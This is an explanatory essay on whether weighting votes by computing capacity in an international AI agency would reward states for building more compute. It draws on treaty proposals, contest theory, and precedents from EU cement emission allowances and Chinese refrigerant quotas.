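# Whether compute-weighted voting rewards the activity an AI agency should restrain

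## What is compute-weighted voting, and what would the agency restrain?

Compute-weighted voting gives each member state of an international organisation votes in proportion to its computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). The organisation would be an AI agency, which states would create by treaty to set limits on AI development and check that members keep them. Such an agency is usually compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites.

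Compute here means the stock of specialised chips in data centres that are used to train and run AI systems. It is often measured in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same performance. A single training run is measured in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, and its total depends on how many chips it uses and for how long. The stock of chips and the computation in a run are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them.

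Under weighted voting, members of an organisation hold different numbers of votes. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, a rough historical note from the research group Forethought, traces the practice to the international commodity organisations that followed the First World War. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank adopted it at the end of the Second World War, while the rest of the United Nations system used majority voting, with vetoes for the permanent members of the Security Council. In the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries pushed back against weighted votes. The weights have to be based on something countable. At the IMF they are based largely on each member's financial quota, and compute would be a new basis. Under a strictly proportional rule, a state's share of the votes would equal its share of all members' compute.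 That share would therefore change when other members build more compute, or when a large member joins or leaves.

The objection to such a rule is that it would reward states with influence for adding compute, which the agency's members created it to restrain. If votes follow compute, a state that builds more data centres gets a larger say in everything the agency decides, including how much anyone may build. Governments therefore have a reason to build more whether they want looser limits or tighter ones, because they need votes either way.

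### Three things an agency might restrain

The last step of that argument assumes that more compute means more of what the agency restrains, which is only sometimes true. An agency might restrain the total stock of compute, dangerous training runs, or compute that isn't subject to inspection, and the strength of the objection differs in each case.

If a treaty capped the chips each state may hold, or slowed the growth of the world's stock, compute-weighted voting would directly reward what the agency exists to limit, because every new data centre would add to both a state's compute and its votes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partial restriction, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without a certified system for regulating frontier AI (the largest models, which may threaten national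 security) could not import state-of-the-art chips. Certified states could go on importing them, so the agreement would limit who may accumulate compute and on what terms, but not the world's total.

A limit on training runs is different. The clearest example is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The agreement would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence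 or makes the rules harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI systems, and serving those systems to users also takes chips. A country could therefore double its data centres to serve them, doubling its compute and its raw vote count, without carrying out a forbidden run.

A state with most of the votes might never break the rule, but a state with almost none could. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might get 40% of that. On those assumptions, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A thousand chips is less than 0.1% of the American stock in late 2025.

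The size of a training run is itself a proxy. Belfield explains that governments would rather tie scrutiny to what a model can do, but they often learn that only after training or release, so they use compute thresholds as a proxy for capabilities and risks. When he wrote, the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny was 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher than the line at which the MIRI researchers would prohibit training altogether. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data make models trained at a given scale more capable over time, and that near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) were only slightly above their prohibited level. Votes weighted by compute would thus measure danger only indirectly, using chips as a proxy for training runs, which are themselves a proxy for capabilities.

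The objection still has some force, for two reasons. First, the largest training runs require a very large stock of chips. Belfield projected that a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run, which he thought possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power. If the agency restrained only runs of that size, most of the work of breaking the rule would be assembling the chips. Second, a state with a large stock, all of it on permitted work, could leave the agreement and start a forbidden run much sooner than a state that first had to buy the hardware. Building up the stock would then be dangerous because of this option, even if it did no harm at the time, which is an argument for restraining the stock after all. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how likely a member is to leave.

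The objection is weakest if the agency restrains only hidden compute, because it then has no reason to oppose a data centre whose chips its inspectors can see. The methods for finding hidden compute are fairly concrete. Scher and colleagues list supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, monitoring of power consumption, challenge inspections (on-demand inspections of suspected sites), whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

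If votes came only from compute that the agency can count, a secret data centre would earn none. States would therefore have a reason to build in the open, which is roughly what the agency wants. But more chips would still mean more sites to inspect, and a state might declare most of its chips to gain votes while hiding a small share. A run just over 10^24 FLOP needs so few chips that the hidden share could be enough for one.

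Belfield and the MIRI researchers both put their main limits on training runs and secrecy. The objection therefore applies in full only to an agency that limits the quantity of chips more strictly than the ones they outline. Against their agencies, it depends on the extra premise that a larger stock of chips makes forbidden runs more likely, quicker, or harder to detect.

### How designs for an AI agency allot votes

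Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the most explicit scheme of weighted votes. This work-in-progress note describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would stop frontier training outside the project, but would together fund training runs considerably larger than would otherwise happen, perhaps by three or ten times.

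Votes in the project follow equity, each member's stake as an investor. The United States would hold 52% and the other founding members 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it in equal portions and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, although only countries would vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has alone. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With the nine founders in the note's draft treaty, that makes six governments. (The United States and the other founders together have 67% of the equity, which clears the two-thirds line by a hair.)

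A rich state can acquire more equity, just as it can acquire more compute, but the two would encourage different behaviour. A member that wanted more votes would have to invest in the common project, whose data centres have kill switches that the leadership of every founding member can use. Building its own data centres would earn it no extra votes. The founders' shares are also fixed. Forethought justifies the American share of 52% on grounds of political feasibility, given American dominance in the economy, politics and especially AI. Strength in AI therefore counts once, when the founders negotiate their shares, and no formula rewards it afterwards.

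The MIRI researchers' treaty exists in two versions that distribute power differently. *Article III* of the version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every party has one vote. A 15-member Executive Council would hold day-to-day power. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten seats would go to members elected on a geographic basis for two-year terms. Each council member would have one vote. A simple majority would decide most questions, including whether to approve a challenge inspection, but appointing or recalling the agency's Director-General would require two-thirds.

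This Council would control the limits. If delay poses a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds or the size of computing cluster that the treaty covers, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council should seek consensus, and it votes if it hasn't reached one after 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The United States would have one of the fifteen votes, regardless of how many chips it owned.

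In the version by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, on the grounds that decision-making should reflect geopolitical realities. It could later admit other states "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development". This version has no formula, but it may still give governments some incentive to build up compute. A government that hoped for a seat would have a reason to acquire leverage, and a large stock of compute is one form of leverage, as is control over the machines that make chips. The reward would be a seat or nothing, at the discretion of the existing members, who could refuse a state that had built up its compute in order to get in.

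Belfield ties scrutiny and access to compute. His International AI Agency would promote research and the sharing of benefits, develop safeguards and monitor compliance with them. A key inducement to take part would be the supply of advanced chips. A state would therefore submit to oversight before receiving chips, whereas compute-weighted voting would give a state votes over the oversight once it had them.

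So Forethought's project allocates votes by money and the MIRI treaty allocates them by seat, but neither counts chips. Evidence about a rule based on chips has to come largely from bodies that weight votes by something else, such as the IMF's quotas, and from schemes that gave firms emission allowances according to their past output.

The newest institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), counts votes by member. At China's invitation, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its council decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, and its purposes are mostly cooperation, access and common standards, according to the law professor Magliveras (2026). None of the 29 belongs to the G7 or the EU, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. By November,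 China had ratified the agreement and there were 38 founding members, according to the foreign ministry in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian site Klerk.ru, reports Russia's acceptance and gives 26 November as the date of entry into force. Entry into force requires three ratifications, so the date is uncertain without confirmation of a third.

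### Who holds the compute

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the research group Epoch AI to report that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. By its count, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, China had 231,000 and the other G7 countries combined had 79,000.

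These are estimates, and the amounts are changing quickly. Abecassis and colleagues also cite expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 of over $300 billion by American companies and nearly $100 billion in China. That ratio is closer to three to one than to the five to one for existing compute, so the shares could shift within a few years, depending on what each side's money buys. The underlying data cover AI supercomputers, so a voting rule would have to specify whether smaller installations count, and which country's total each data centre counts towards. An American company's site in France might add to the American total or to the French one, and the choice would change which government had a reason to attract it.

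If every state joined, a strictly proportional rule would give the United States about 75% of the votes, enough for a simple or two-thirds majority on its own. Forethought's project, designed to be acceptable in Washington, would give it only 52%. But if the United States stayed out and everyone else joined, China's 15% of world compute would become 60% of the votes. Among WAICO's original 29 signatories, with no American or EU compute in the pool, China would hold at least three-quarters of the votes.

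## How does a vote formula give a state a reason to build compute?

Suppose five states, A to E, join an agency that allots votes in proportion to compute. They hold 75, 15, 5, 3 and 2 units of compute, 100 in total, so each state's units are also its percentage of the votes. The shares of A and B roughly match those of the United States and China.

A state's vote share is v = c/C, where c is its own compute and C is everyone's combined. If E, with 2 of the 100 existing units, builds one more while the others build nothing, its share rises from 2% to 3/101, or 2.97%. If A, with 75 units, builds that unit instead, its share rises from 75% to 76/101, or 75.25%. The same unit adds almost four times as much to E's share as to A's.

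This happens because a new unit adds to the total as well as to the builder's stock, and A, which owns most of the total, mostly dilutes its own votes. For small additions, the share gained per unit is

(1 − v)/C

which is the marginal reward. (Differentiating c/C with everyone else's compute held fixed gives (C − c)/C², which is the same thing.) For E the formula gives 0.98 percentage points, slightly more than the true 0.97, because a whole unit is not quite a small addition. The marginal reward shrinks as the state's own share grows and as the world's stock grows. It is largest for a state with no compute at all.

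A gains little vote share from each unit it adds, but it has to build a lot to keep its share when other states build. If E adds one unit, A's share falls from 75% to 74.26%. A then has to build three units to get back to 75%, because each unit it adds also raises the total. In general, a state with vote share v needs v/(1 − v) new units to offset each unit built elsewhere, which is 3 for A and about 0.02 for E.

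If all five states double their compute, no state's share of the votes changes, but the agency has twice as much compute to oversee. The next unit a state adds will then gain it about half as many votes as before.

### The reward as a subsidy

To compare votes with the cost of chips, suppose that holding all the votes is worth V to a state and that a unit of compute costs p. One more unit then brings votes worth V(1 − v)/C, so the votes repay this fraction of its cost:

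V(1 − v)/(pC)

Here pC is the cost of the world's stock of compute at current prices. If V is $100 billion and the stock is worth $2 trillion, each of the 100 units costs $20 billion. Adding a unit gains E votes worth $980 million, a subsidy of 4.9%, and gains A votes worth $250 million, a subsidy of 1.25%.

| State | Compute (units) | Vote share | Share after adding one unit | Part of the cost that votes repay |
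|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75% | 75.25% | 1.25% |
| B | 15 | 15% | 15.84% | 4.25% |
| C | 5 | 5% | 5.94% | 4.75% |
| D | 3 | 3% | 3.96% | 4.85% |
| E | 2 | 2% | 2.97% | 4.9% |

The $100 billion figure keeps the arithmetic simple, and real votes could be worth far less. V must cover the useful life of the chips, so if chips are obsolete after five years, V is the value of holding the votes for five years.

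A 4.9% subsidy only matters for data centres that nearly pay for themselves. If E expects a project to return 97 cents on the dollar, the votes make it worth building, but if E expects 80 cents, they don't. The votes only have to cover the loss on a project, not its full price, so they could lead E to build data centres that cost more than the votes are worth.

The formula would give votes to governments, but companies build most of the compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, though its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total. A government that wanted more votes would therefore have to offer companies incentives to build, such as tax breaks, cheap power or faster permits. Without such incentives, the formula wouldn't change what companies build.

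The subsidy formula also assumes that each 1% of the votes is worth 1% of V. With majority thresholds, though, extra votes matter only when they change who can pass or block a decision. With 75% of the votes, A already wins any decision that needs a simple majority or two-thirds, so another unit gains it nothing there. To take away A's two-thirds majority, the other four would have to raise their combined stock from 25 units to more than 37.5. The first dozen units they added would gain them nothing, but the next would give them a joint veto over major decisions. As they neared that point, A would have a strong reason to build two units for every one of theirs.

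A leader with a narrower majority could lose it more easily. Under Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, based on equity. If votes were based on compute instead, and the United States had 52 of 100 units, the other members could end its simple majority by adding four units to their 48. Extra votes would help the United States less with major decisions, because most of the founders must also approve them.

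Governments can rarely predict which coalitions will form over an agency's lifetime, or how close the votes will be. Averaged over these possibilities, the value of one more percentage point of vote share changes more smoothly than any single threshold suggests. Assuming that every point is worth the same is therefore a tolerable starting point for most states, though it works badly for a state that knows it is close to a threshold.

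### When the agency counts

We have assumed so far that a new unit of compute earns votes as soon as a state builds it. Whether it does in practice depends on the base period, the year or years whose figures set each state's votes.

If the agency permanently fixes votes by the compute that states held in some past year, nothing a state builds now can change its share, so the formula doesn't reward building more. The same reasoning applies to free emission allowances. *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, by Böhringer and Lange, examines the EU's plan to grandfather allowances, or give them to firms according to past use. It explains that the choice of scheme may affect efficiency if firms anticipate how future allocations depend on their upcoming decisions. Fixing votes by a past year therefore removes the reward only if governments believe that the agency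 will never switch to a later year.

Announcing a future base period gives states a reason to rush to acquire chips. Suppose the members agree that each state's compute at the end of next year will fix its votes for twenty years. The votes will outlast the chips, so each chip is worth more than under a regular recount. If five years of votes are worth $100 billion, twenty years are worth $400 billion (without discounting later years), and E's subsidy rises from 4.9% to 19.6%. The subsidy drops to zero when the period closes, so until then E has a reason to bring forward planned purchases, or even to lease chips just for the counting date. The rush could begin before any announcement if governments guess during the treaty talks that the agency will use a recent year.

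Under updating, the agency recalculates votes from newer figures, perhaps every year, so the reward for building compute never ends. Updating would also penalise a state for cutting first. If A retires 25 of its 75 units and nobody else does, its share falls from 75% to 66.7%, right on the two-thirds line. If all five states cut by the same proportion, such as a third, no share changes.

Updating might do no harm in one case, a closed emissions trading scheme with a fixed number of firms. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, cites Böhringer and Lange's result that continually updating the base year in such a scheme can still lead to the best possible outcome. A cap fixes total emissions, so firms that want a larger allocation later cannot raise the total and can only bid up the price of allowances.

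An AI agency would have the same protection if it fixed the world's stock of compute and let states trade permits to hold it. E could add a unit only if another state gave one up. Each added unit would then gain any state, large or small, 1/C of the votes. Competition for votes would raise the price of permits, whereas without a binding cap it raises the number of chips.

### Location or ownership

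The agency also has to decide which state a data centre's compute counts toward. Suppose a company from A builds a unit in E that it would otherwise have built at home. If the agency counts by location, A has 74 units and E has 3, so one percentage point of the votes moves from A to E. The company pays for the chips, so E pays only for any incentives it used to attract the company.

Governments already compete for data centres without votes at stake. In February 2026, India's finance minister proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve cloud customers worldwide from data centres in India, according to The Indian Express' *Cloud giants cheer Budget 2026 proposal for tax-free ride* (2026). The head of Salesforce's South Asian business expected the measure to attract $50 billion of data-centre investment by 2030. Allocating votes by where compute is located would give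 governments another reason to offer such deals. A tax break mostly costs the host money, but a host could also attract companies with lax rules or light inspection, which would directly undermine the agency's purpose.

If the agency counts compute by ownership, the unit in E counts toward A's total. E then gains no votes by hosting it, so it has a reason to favour its own companies over foreign ones. A has a reason to help its companies build, whether at home or abroad.

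The choice would move a lot of votes. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment value, the paper's proxy for compute. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value, probably an underestimate because little public information is available about projects in China. In the five-state example, if A's companies ran half of the ten units in states C, D and E, counting by operator would raise A's share from 75% to 80% and halve the combined share of those three states.

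These two ways of counting match two principles of international law that Richardson and colleagues describe. A state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. Two states can therefore have claims over the same data centre, and neither government necessarily controls it.

Location is at least easy to establish. Ownership can be split between the building's landlord, the chips' owner and the cloud provider, each from a different country. Richardson and colleagues found no identifiable operator for 53% of their projects, which made up 36% of the value. IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reports that a bill before India's parliament in August 2026 would simplify the tax exemption and recognise leased data centres as well as owned ones. An agency that counted by ownership would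 have to decide whether a leased centre belongs to the landlord's country or the tenant's. The Global Compute Registry that the think tank CFG proposes in *Enhancing global AI governance* would track who owns large clusters and require the owners to report location and capacity. The registry could supply figures for counting by location or by ownership, but the agency would still have to choose between them.

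States have fought over this question before, about ships. The treaty that set up the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization, reserved at least eight of the 14 seats on its safety committee for "the largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the members elected neither Liberia nor Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*. Both countries let foreign owners register ships under their flags, and the members had tried to discount those registrations. The Court's advisory opinion of 1960, *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization*, found that the members had not constituted the committee properly, because the treaty's wording referred to the nations with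 the most registered tonnage.

Six open registries, led by Liberia and Panama, now account for about 60% of the world's fleet, according to the International Chamber of Shipping's (2025) submission to the US Federal Maritime Commission. The Chamber, a trade association with an interest in defending these registries, describes their compliance with safety and labour standards as consistently high, so attracting foreign assets need not mean lax rules. The comparison with data centres is also imperfect, because a shipowner can change flags on paper, whereas moving a data centre means moving chips and finding power for them. A company's place of incorporation is more like a flag, so registrations of convenience would be a bigger danger if the agency counted compute by ownership and accepted incorporation as proof of nationality.

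### What happens when rivals all compete for votes

If one state builds compute for votes, the others will probably respond. In the standard model of such a competition, published by the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980, several rivals spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. This is c/C again, with a chance of the prize in place of a share of the votes. *That's the ticket* (Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy, 2019) shows that n equal, risk-neutral rivals each spend (n − 1)/n² of the prize's value. Two rivals together spend half of what the prize is worth, four spend 75% and five spend 80%. Each rival keeps spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings, and ignores how much that dollar lowers the others' chances.

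States would divide the votes rather than draw lots for them. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2018), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, show that theory predicts the same spending either way. In their laboratory experiment, people spent less when they shared the prize than when a lottery awarded it, but typically still more than the theory predicts.

Chowdhury and colleagues also found overspending in a lottery version of the game. Groups of four played for a prize of 160 pence, for which the theory predicts bids of 30 pence each. The average bid was about 52 pence under the usual instructions and 41 pence when the researchers ran the game as a raffle with numbered tickets. Even at 41 pence, the four players together spend slightly more than the prize is worth. The same four people played together for 30 rounds, so they had ample opportunity to learn to limit their bids.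 People playing for small sums in a university laboratory are weak evidence about finance ministries, but the results don't suggest that rivals will easily recognize that the race is futile and stop.

Thresholds make the competition more wasteful. In Cason and colleagues' model, two rivals who share a prize of 100 according to performance, with little luck involved, use up 24 of it between them. If the better performer takes everything, they use up all 100. A vote decided by a single majority threshold is closer to the winner-take-all case, because whoever passes the threshold wins the whole decision.

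A contest for shares wastes less when the shares are unequal. Bitcoin mining is a real contest of this kind, because it pays miners in proportion to the computing power they contribute, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) explains. *HaPPY-Mine* (2021) shows that when miners' costs differ, those with the lowest costs end up with the largest shares, and those with costs above a cut-off stay out. Each miner adds machines until the last one earns what it costs, which happens when V(1 − v)/(pC) equals 1. Together, miners therefore spend a fraction of the prize equal to 1 minus the sum of their squared shares. That fraction is 80% with five equal shares, as in Tullock's model, but only 41% with shares of 75%, 15%, 5%, 3% and 2%.

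A large lead also discourages the states behind. Sorokin and Matros (2026) point out in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* that, in Tullock's model, extra effort by the leader always makes the trailing player's effort less effective. If A adds 25 units, E's marginal reward falls from 0.98 points to 0.79. But if the other four add 25 units between them, A's marginal reward rises from 0.25 to 0.32. A therefore has more reason to build when the others challenge it, and if it does build, they have less reason to continue.

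Unlike a miner's machines, which earn nothing except the prize, an AI data centre has paying customers. The states would therefore lose only the shortfall on data centres that companies would not otherwise have built. If, for illustration, each 1% of subsidy led to 1% more compute, A would add 0.94 units and the other four states 1.12 between them, at the rates in the table and before the states respond to one another. That is about $41 billion of extra hardware, but the net loss on it would be well under $1 billion, because most of it would nearly pay for itself. Little of the prize would be wasted, but the agency would still have 2% more compute to oversee. Almost half of the increase would be in A, because it has by far the most compute, even though its subsidy per unit is the smallest.

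## What did firms do when emission and chemical quotas followed past output?

The arithmetic of vote shares implies that states would build somewhat more compute if votes were weighted by it. Nobody has tried such a system, but governments have often given firms valuable rights in proportion to their past emissions or output, and in a few cases researchers have measured how the firms responded.

Several of these cases come from emissions trading, in which a government caps total emissions and requires firms to hand in one allowance for every tonne they emit. Firms can buy allowances from one another, but many schemes have also given large numbers away. Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, explain how the reasons for this changed. The American acid rain programme used free allowances to compensate the owners of existing plants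 for a change in the rules. The European Union later used them to discourage cement, steel and chemical firms from moving production and its emissions to countries without a carbon price.

American and European schemes also differed in how long an allocation lasted. Most American programmes used a historical baseline to fix allocations for up to thirty years, according to *Impact of the allowance allocation on prices and efficiency* (Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats, 2005). European governments set allocations for three years and then for five, so a firm could suspect that this year's emissions would count in the next round. Neuhoff and colleagues warned that this would give firms perverse incentives in running their plants and in investing.

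### How updating changes a firm's choices

Suppose an allowance costs €20, and every tonne a plant emits this year earns it an extra half an allowance in the next round. Emitting a tonne then costs the firm a net €10 (ignoring interest), so it will reject any measure that costs more than €10 per tonne saved. With a fixed allocation, it would pay up to €20. Rosendahl (2008) states in *Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating* that, at any given allowance price, updating allocations in this way gives firms less incentive to cut emissions.

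Under a fixed cap, though, firms can only bid up the price of allowances, possibly by a lot. In a simple model, the price equals the cost of the last measure needed to meet the cap divided by (1 − s), where s is the fraction of a future allowance that each emitted tonne earns. If that measure costs €10 a tonne, the price has to reach €20 before firms adopt it when s is 0.5, and €50 when s is 0.8. In Rosendahl's simulations, too, the price is most likely several times the cost of cutting emissions, unless the government auctions a significant share of the allowances. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering* finds that firms don't gain overall from the higher price, because it exactly offsets the shorter time for which each free allocation lasts.

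Böhringer and Lange's finding that updating can be harmless applies only to closed schemes like this one. For a small open scheme, where firms trade allowances at a price set elsewhere, they conclude that the ideal allocation must not depend on anything a firm decided in the earlier period. A small state buying AI chips is closer to the open case, because it pays a world price that its own purchases barely affect.

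The closed case is also fragile. Rosendahl shows that the cheapest way of meeting the cap may be unattainable if the cost of cutting emissions rises too fast. If firms can save allowances for later, or the government caps the allowance price, updating changes when firms cut emissions.

### European cement plants

The best measurement of what firms do comes from Europe's cement industry. Most of its emissions come from making clinker, which firms grind and blend into cement. From 2013, a clinker plant received free allowances based on its historical output, but it lost half of them if its output in the previous year had fallen below 50% of the historical level. Below 25% it lost three-quarters, and below 10% it lost all of them. The EU wanted to stop giving full allocations to plants that were barely running.

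In an example from Branger and colleagues, a plant that used to make a million tonnes of clinker a year would make only 400,000 in a slump. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches the 50% threshold and keeps allowances worth about €2.9 million, at €8 each. Covering the extra emissions takes €640,000 worth of allowances. That leaves the firm about €2.25 million, or €22 for each extra tonne, to offset its losses on clinker that local customers don't want. Shipping a tonne of clinker from Alexandria to Rotterdam cost roughly €20 by one estimate they cite, so the reward could pay to ship the extra clinker a similar distance.

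To find out how many plants did this, Branger and colleagues had to estimate what each would have made without the thresholds. Plants don't publish their output, but they report emissions, which track clinker production closely. The researchers used data from earlier years to predict the 2012 output of 246 plants, based on national cement consumption and GDP and on each plant's size, carbon intensity and access to the coast. They simulated the prediction 10,000 times to measure its uncertainty, then compared it with the plants' actual output.

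Firms responded strongly where demand had collapsed. In countries where cement consumption had fallen by more than 30% since 2007, the thresholds should have cut the allocations of 50 of the 117 plants, but only 20 plants lost any. An unusual number of plants in those countries ran just above 25% or 50% of their historical level. Output was 28% higher than predicted in Spain and 56% higher in Greece. In countries with healthier demand, where few plants were near a threshold, the researchers found no clear increase in output. Across the EU, they estimate that firms made 6.4 million tonnes of extra clinker, about 5% of the total, and emitted an extra 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The clinker estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes.

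In the countries where demand had collapsed, firms exported an estimated 3.3 of the 7.2 million extra tonnes of clinker, either as clinker or in cement. The researchers attribute the rest to firms putting more clinker in their cement than it needed, in place of cheaper and cleaner additives, although firms may also have stockpiled some. Companies also moved production between their own plants. Judging by emissions, one Spanish firm raised output at one plant from 42% to 50% of its historical level, while cutting its other two from 57% to 46% and from 68% to 56%. Moving production this way gains a firm allowances without increasing the total amount of clinker it makes.

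These estimates assume that the prediction is right and that the allocation rule didn't affect how much cement Europeans bought or what they paid for it. Interviews support the second assumption and the main finding. Cement executives told researchers that they adjusted output to reach the thresholds.

The steps in the rule made the incentive much stronger than a proportional rule would have. If allowances had simply followed output, each extra tonne of clinker in the example would have earned about €5.80 in allowances and cost €6.40 in emissions. That would have cancelled most of the carbon price, but it wouldn't have paid firms to make clinker they had no customer for. Branger and colleagues estimate that the thresholds reduced free allocation by 4%, whereas a proportional rule would have reduced it by 32%. An AI agency that gave states an extra vote at each of several compute thresholds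 would create the same kind of jump, and states just below a threshold would have by far the strongest reason to build more compute.

### The race for Chinese refrigerant quotas

The cement plants mostly increased output from their existing kilns. China's refrigerant makers built new factories, so their case is closer to a race to build data centres.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are refrigerants that don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In October 2016, the Kigali Amendment brought them under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. China must keep its production and use of HFCs at or below a baseline from 2024, then cut them to 10% below the baseline by 2029 and 80% below it by 2045. The baseline depends on average production and use in 2020–2022, so producers knew more than three years in advance which years would count.

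They also had an idea of what a quota could be worth. China Chemical Reporter, a trade journal, reported in 2020 that prices of the previous generation of refrigerants had risen significantly when quotas made them scarce. Some producers therefore sped up construction of HFC plants in 2019 to compete for quotas in the base years. That year the industry added annual capacity of 80,000 tonnes for R32, used in household air conditioners, 60,000 tonnes for R125, and 30,000 tonnes for R134a, used in cars.

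Refrigerant producers expected their market shares in 2020–2022 to determine their shares of the future quota, according to *Air conditioning start-up in peak season* (2021), a report by the Chinese market-data firm SMM. This led to a price war. Juhua raised its refrigerant output and sales by more than 20% in 2020, while its rival Sanmei reduced both to limit its losses. The Securities Times' *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑* (2023) reports that Juhua's net profit fell by 89%, from 899 million yuan to 95 million. Sanmei's also fell by 66%, so holding back only partly protected it from the low prices. According to SMM, analysts generally preferred Juhua's strategy because they expected the company to gain market share in the long run.

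By the end of the base period, R32 cost about 18,000 yuan a tonne to make and sold for 12,000 to 14,000, or 67% to 78% of its cost. A manager at the producer Yonghe told the Securities Times that the company had stopped making R32 a month or two earlier, because its sales over the period would already earn it roughly enough quota. A Sanmei employee pointed out that sales in 2023 would no longer affect the quota, so there was no reason to keep selling at a loss.

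It's hard to explain those two statements without the base period. But the pandemic reduced demand for refrigerants in the same three years, and a slump can start a price war without a quota. Firms with expensive plants often keep producing at a loss as long as the price covers their running costs. So the quota was one cause of the losses, but nobody has estimated its share the way Branger and colleagues did for cement.

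The race left China with far more factories than it could use. The table's output and capacity figures come from the Securities Times, and its quotas come from the commodity-data firm SunSirs.

| Gas | Capacity added in 2019 (tonnes a year) | Output in 2021 (tonnes) | Capacity in September 2022 (tonnes a year) | Production quota for 2026 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R32 | 80,000 | 244,000 | 502,000 | 281,500 |
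| R125 | 60,000 | 157,000 | 342,000 | 167,600 |
| R134a | 30,000 | 151,000 | 335,000 | 211,500 |

Output in 2021 was less than half of 2022 capacity, and the 2026 quotas for the three gases would use only 56% of that capacity. When higher sales in a base period earn larger quotas, each firm has a reason to have spare capacity ready, though firms may also have built some of it because they expected demand to grow.

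In December 2021, before the base period ended, the Chinese government prohibited new or expanded capacity for five HFCs from the start of 2022, except for projects whose environmental assessments it had already approved, according to IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*. The five gases made up more than 75% of Chinese HFC production, and the freeze came two years before the treaty required one, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. But half of the existing capacity was idle, so firms could still raise output throughout 2022 without building anything.

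China has a generous baseline. In 2023 it used HFCs equivalent to 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, only 85% of its cap, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*. The cap is therefore about 905 million tonnes. Even after the 10% cut due by 2029, China could use about 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023, and the following cut isn't due until 2035.

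The race to sell more HFCs in the base years can't explain the whole gap between China's cap and its later use, because the treaty adds an allowance for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the older refrigerants that HFCs replaced. A developing country's baseline is its average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65% of its HCFC baseline. China would have received this addition even if no company had sold an extra tonne. Base-year output still raised the cap, but the gap doesn't measure the size of that effect.

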